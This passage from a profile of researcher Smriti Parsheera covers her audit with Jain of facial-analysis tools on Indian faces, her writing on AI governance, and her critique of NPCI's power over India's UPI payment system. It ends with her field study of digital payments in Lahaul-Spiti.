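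An earlier American audit had found that Face++ misclassified only 2.5% of women in a set of African and European politicians. Jain and Parsheera concluded that good results on one population do not carry over to another. They also suspected that the company had fixed the weakness an even earlier study had exposed, without improving the tool for everyone.

The gap is large enough to support the first conclusion, but its cause is less certain. The two audits used different photographs and took place at different times, and the researchers could not inspect the software or its training data. Jain acknowledged that he could not tell whether the bias came from the model or the data.

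Age estimates were poor for everyone. Jain and Parsheera counted an estimate as correct if it fell within ten years of the stated age, but the tools still failed on 14.3% to 42.2% of people. With a two-year allowance, they failed on 71% to 84%. They tended to guess too young, particularly for older people. FaceX had the highest error rate with the ten-year allowance, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to it because it returned fixed age ranges and the researchers had to use the midpoint as its estimate.

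Women made up only 11% of the dataset, and just 14 people in it had registered as third gender. The tools offered only "male" or "female", so they could not classify any of the 14 correctly. The researchers also had no reliable data on caste and chose not to guess it from surnames.

Most importantly, Jain and Parsheera did not test recognition itself, so their results cannot show how often a police system matches the wrong person. The results do give buyers a reason to demand tests on Indian faces. Jain and Parsheera worried that companies might cite the low error rates for most people as proof that the technology works, and they repeated that greater accuracy could encourage more harmful uses. Vidushi Marda made a similar point to Scroll.in, arguing that facial recognition in India is dangerous whether or not it works.

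Later research suggests that which group faces more errors depends on the task. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), which cites the workshop version of the audit, tested detection on images with added blur, noise and other distortions. Errors were more common for older people, people with darker skin and people who looked masculine, whereas women had fared worse in the Indian test of gender classification.

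*IndicFairFace* (2026) introduced a dataset balanced across Indian regions to test models that connect images with text. Its creators used face-detection software to filter the photographs, so the dataset is less suitable for measuring how often detection fails.

The 2021 figures are for old versions of the four tools. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering gender and age estimates in Azure Face, and existing customers lost access a year later. Amazon kept both functions.

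### Wider writing on AI

Parsheera wrote about bias in AI before she studied facial recognition. In *A Gendered Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper for an ITU conference, she argued that unequal power in the field affects what AI systems learn and whom they serve. She proposed public standards for building fairness into AI from the start, research on tools to apply those standards, and work to reduce gender distortions in data.

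She is more doubtful about technical fixes in her work on facial recognition. By 2019 she was asking whether better recognition of particular groups would lead to fairer treatment of those groups or make them easier to target. Better data might have helped Face++ classify Indian women correctly, but it would not settle whether an employer or police force should use the tool.

While at NIPFP, Parsheera contributed to *Responsible AI: A Global Policy Framework* (2019), a book from ITechLaw, an international association of technology lawyers. The book proposes principles for organisations that develop or use AI, including accountability, transparency, fairness and privacy. It had many contributors, so its recommendations are not hers alone.

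She continued writing on AI governance with *Codes and Coalitions* in 2021. In the audit, she and Jain cited her work from that year when they argued that AI policy must take account of a country's laws, institutions and state capacity. They thought Western tests of fairness could miss discrimination by caste, religion or class. Their own data could not measure it either.

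## What is her critique of India's digital public infrastructure?

Parsheera did much of her work on digital public infrastructure while she was at CyberBRICS. She accepts that India's shared identity and payment systems have grown enormously and brought benefits, but she criticises the power of the organisations that run them and the exclusion of some people from the systems.

### How a UPI payment works

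India Stack is the brand name for India's shared digital systems. Its best-known part is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts within seconds. UPI handled 23.2 billion payments in May 2026, according to Business Today's *UPI processed 23.2 billion transactions in May* (2026).

In a 2024 article for the Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) at the University of Pennsylvania, Parsheera uses the example of an ICICI Bank customer who uses Google Pay to send money to someone who uses Paytm and banks with the State Bank of India. The two people don't need to use the same bank or app. The customer enters the amount and a PIN, and Google Pay sends the request through a partner bank to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the network. NPCI instructs ICICI Bank to debit the customer's account and the State Bank to credit the recipient's,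 then confirms the payment.

NPCI owns UPI and sets its rules in circulars that banks and apps must follow. It is a non-profit owned by banks and payment companies and authorised by the RBI, the central bank. Apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay run on its network and compete for customers.

UPI is the "cashless" layer of India Stack. The "presence-less" layer uses Aadhaar to check identity remotely, and the "paperless" layer includes electronic signatures and DigiLocker, which stores official documents. The "consent" layer is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which lets a person, for example, have a bank send their account records to a lender.

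### The "alt big tech" argument

UPI makes competing apps work together from the start, whereas Parsheera's 2017 competition paper had proposed this only as an occasional remedy against dominant companies. In a 2022 paper, *India's Policy Responses to Big Tech*, she described open standards like UPI's as a new way to limit the power of large technology companies, alongside competition cases and regulation. Besides UPI and DEPA, she studied the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), which is meant to connect buyers and sellers across different apps so that they depend less on marketplaces such as Amazon and Flipkart.

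But whoever runs the shared system may gain the same kind of power. Parsheera calls this "alt big tech" and points to four features: a state-backed monopoly, an advantage in collecting data, control over who can take part, and control of the technical standards. She acknowledges that these operators' business aims are very different from those of big technology companies. NPCI and ONDC, for example, must reinvest any profit.

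Her main example is NPCI. In 2011 a government advisory group led by Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur and first head of the UIDAI, proposed that "private companies with a public purpose" own such systems. The group expected them to be natural monopolies because they cost a lot to set up and have strong network effects, so it saw a role for competing operators with connected networks.

The RBI started a process to license competitors to NPCI in 2019, but has not authorised any. It said no applicant had proposed anything innovative enough. Parsheera notes that commentators suggested other reasons, including the threat to NPCI's power and worries about large technology companies in payments.

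NPCI makes decisions that affect competition between the companies that depend on it. It caps payment apps' market shares and decides how fast a new app can grow. WhatsApp, for instance, could add users to its payment service only in stages until the end of 2024. NPCI also has its own products, including the RuPay card network, and it connected RuPay credit cards to UPI. Parsheera argues that such arrangements deserve the same scrutiny as a large technology company's deals.

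She wants viable competitors to NPCI, public access to information about it, and fair procedures for its decisions. She argues that the operators should have to show that they serve the public and help competition. She places this responsibility on Indian agencies, and partly on the international organisations and donors that promote such systems abroad.

These are principles rather than a detailed plan. The article does not specify which regulator should review NPCI's rules or how competing networks would connect. Its case that NPCI has power is also stronger than its case that NPCI has abused that power. Without a competitor, it is hard to know whether users are missing out on a better service.

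### The reply from Rahul Matthan

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal, replied in January 2023 in *Alt Big Tech* (Matthan, 2023), an issue of his newsletter *Ex Machina*. He had no objection to stronger rules on privacy and data security, but thought Parsheera's paper put too much emphasis on private ownership. The RBI supervises NPCI and has a seat on its board. NPCI also has so many owners that none can use it for their own commercial advantage, as the owner of a big technology company can.

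Matthan also argued that systems like UPI need a new kind of regulatory institution to maintain the central registries, check that new apps follow the technical rules, and test new products for unintended harm. Traditional regulators lack the expertise and staff for this, but the work is too important to outsource to an ordinary company. A non-profit with many owners can hire the right people while a regulator supervises it.

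Parsheera and Matthan disagree less than this exchange suggests. By 2024 Parsheera had written that private ownership was not in itself the problem, and Matthan accepts the need for governance rules. The remaining questions are whether the RBI's supervision is enough and whether NPCI needs competitors.

Matthan is right that NPCI is subject to oversight, but a seat on the board does not give the public a right to see documents or guarantee an app company a fair hearing. Having many owners prevents any one bank from controlling NPCI. NPCI still has an interest in its own products, including BHIM, a payment app that competes with PhonePe and Google Pay. The need for technical expertise is a good reason to have a specialist body, but not to have only one or to let it compete with the apps it regulates.

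Public ownership would not solve all of this either. In 2024 Parsheera co-wrote a policy brief on digital payments in Brazil and India for Think Tank 20, a research group linked to the G20. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, the country's equivalent of UPI. That makes Pix clearly public, but it also means the central bank regulates a market in which it operates the main system.

### How India regulates NPCI in 2026

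NPCI still maintains that the Right to Information Act, which gives people access to public bodies' records, does not apply to it. The Central Information Commission agreed in 2019, because the government owned no shares in NPCI, appointed none of its directors and did not control its daily work. NPCI has also argued in court that it is not part of the "state" under the Constitution. If that is correct, people generally cannot enforce their fundamental rights against it.

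In The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (2026), Prashant Reddy T. and Yogesh Byadwal argue that the Commission was wrong. State-owned banks have always held most of NPCI's shares, and the government's chief auditor appoints NPCI's auditor, as it does for government companies. Between 2021 and 2025 the government also set aside 87.3 billion rupees to support RuPay debit cards and small UPI payments. The Commission had dismissed the point about shares because state-owned banks are legally separate from the government. Their legal separation settles who owns the shares on paper but doesn't show who has influence in practice.

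The dispute over fees suggests that the government has a lot of influence. Shops have paid no fee on UPI payments since January 2020. By August 2026 Parliament had made a fee possible, according to Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026). Malik's *UPI fee* (2026) reported that shops would pay 0.4% on payments above 2,000 rupees from October 15, with exemptions for small merchants. On October 13, NPCI announced a delay until after Diwali, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). The fee had not started by the end of November.

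Fees could also affect whether NPCI faces a competitor. ThePrint noted that the ban on charging fees made it less attractive to build an alternative to UPI.

NPCI has been slow to use its power over the largest apps. In November 2020 it announced that no app should handle more than 30% of UPI payments. An app that reaches the limit must stop signing up new users, but existing users can keep using it. NPCI has extended the deadline for complying twice, to December 31, 2026, and will probably do so again, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). In October 2026, PhonePe handled 45.1% of payments and Google Pay 31.9%. Their combined share had fallen from 85.1% to 77% in two years.

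PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, said at a Business Standard conference in October that the company's size does not keep anyone out, since about 600 million potential users have yet to join UPI. He has a point, because people can switch apps and still pay anyone. UPI's open standards have made it easier to compete, but after ten years two companies still handle more than three quarters of payments.

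### How India Stack grew

Parsheera traced the wider history in *Stack is the New Black? Evolution and Outcomes of the 'India-Stackification' Process* (Parsheera, 2024), an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*. An earlier CyberBRICS version, subtitled *Access, Adoption and 'Stackification' in Digital India*, uses sources up to January 2023.

The CyberBRICS version follows India Stack from its origins at iSPIRT, the software industry group that helped promote Aadhaar. Several people who had worked on Aadhaar were, or later became, iSPIRT volunteers. The group described four layers on which start-ups could build their businesses, but it does not own any of the products. Parsheera notes that the brand later grew to cover many more systems, that the government claimed it as its own, and that India began to promote the model abroad.

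By 2022 the government's India Stack website included tools for vaccination appointments, online schooling and hospital records. Parsheera lists 12 products, of which eight had no law or other specific legal framework behind them; some had only guidelines or a policy document. She explains their appeal with the idea of a "socio-technical imaginary", a shared picture of the society that a technology will help to create. In India, the picture is of technology overcoming poverty, corruption and weak administration.

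She then compares this picture with international rankings. The World Bank's 2021 index of government technology placed India in the top group of 43 countries. In the bank's 2016 index of digital adoption, India scored 0.8 out of 1 for government services but only 0.22 for expanding people's opportunities and welfare. The United Nations ranked India 100th of 193 countries for electronic government in 2020, with telecommunications infrastructure among its weakest areas.

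These rankings support her claim that government systems advanced faster than people's access to them. But they measure different things, and the 2016 index dates from the year UPI launched, so it reflects little of UPI's effect. Parsheera also notes that such indices tend to overlook the risks of digitisation.

For that reason, she uses principles for digital public services from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The nine principles cover access and users' needs, delivery at speed and scale, and accountability. India does best on speed and scale.

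Access was much less even. In mid-2022, Delhi had 198 internet subscriptions per 100 people (many people have more than one), while Bihar had 35. In a consumer survey, 69% of people using online banking and digital payments were men. These gaps matter most when the state makes a digital service compulsory. During the pandemic, people at first had to book vaccinations through an online portal, and the Supreme Court criticised the government for ignoring those who could not use it.

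Parsheera also finds that departments decide for themselves how much to consult the public. Written comments and closed meetings exclude many people in a country with so many languages and such varied literacy. Accountability is weak too, particularly where private volunteers help build public systems. When someone asked who had created the Aarogya Setu contact-tracing app, its official developer, the National Informatics Centre, said it had no information. The government later clarified the matter.

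The journal article's abstract emphasises coercion more, listing it first among the model's faults. In the CASI article, she cites village officials and health workers who pressed people to get digital health IDs. Enrolment figures therefore do not measure how many people wanted to join.

Parsheera also questions the assumption by DEPA's supporters that easier data sharing always gives people more control. Sharing less data can protect people from profiling and breaches. The CyberBRICS version predates the 2023 Act, so its account of data protection law is out of date.

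### Digital payments in Lahaul-Spiti

National figures show little about how people in remote places use these systems. Parsheera studied this in her home district for her Interledger project, "Pinging Paradise". Most people there belong to Scheduled Tribes, communities that the Constitution recognises as disadvantaged.

In July 2024 she spent a week in Spiti, where she held 15 detailed interviews and many shorter conversations. According to her interim report, *'Pinging Paradise'* (Parsheera, 2024), she used convenience sampling, which means she interviewed people who were available. They included farmers, homemakers, small business owners, bank staff and school employees. She had considered giving each household a basic mobile phone as payment and then studying who used it, but dropped the idea after other researchers raised concerns.

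She also tested the speed of three mobile networks, Reliance Jio, Airtel and the state-owned BSNL, in different places. Much of the road to and within the Spiti valley had no signal. Connections were much better in the main villages, where the towers are, but Hikkim and parts of the Pin valley had no internet access.

Parsheera visited Lahaul that September, where she also chose some interviewees for their location, work or knowledge. In her September 2025 final report, she wrote that everyone she interviewed and their family members had bank accounts. Almost all knew about UPI, but many did not use it. Older women were the least likely to use it, and some younger women who used WhatsApp and YouTube avoided online payments. Shops and temples often displayed UPI codes, yet some people who accepted payments this way did not feel confident sending money themselves. They worried about losing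 money, preferred going to the bank, or left online payments to relatives.

The village of Demul manages without internet access. Its households take turns hosting tourists and share the income. Local coordinators handle bookings for everyone, sometimes by travelling to a place with a signal.

Parsheera also spoke to migrant workers, who were not part of her original plan. Workers from Bihar and Jharkhand often asked employers to send their wages straight to their families through UPI. Workers from Nepal could not do this, so they took cash to informal agents, who charged a commission to transfer it home.

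The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and convenience sampling can miss the people who are hardest to reach. The final report omits the total number of interviews and the speeds she measured. When she wrote it, she was still looking for a journal or book to publish the full paper. But her interviews show why counting bank accounts or UPI codes can overstate how many people are comfortable with digital payments.
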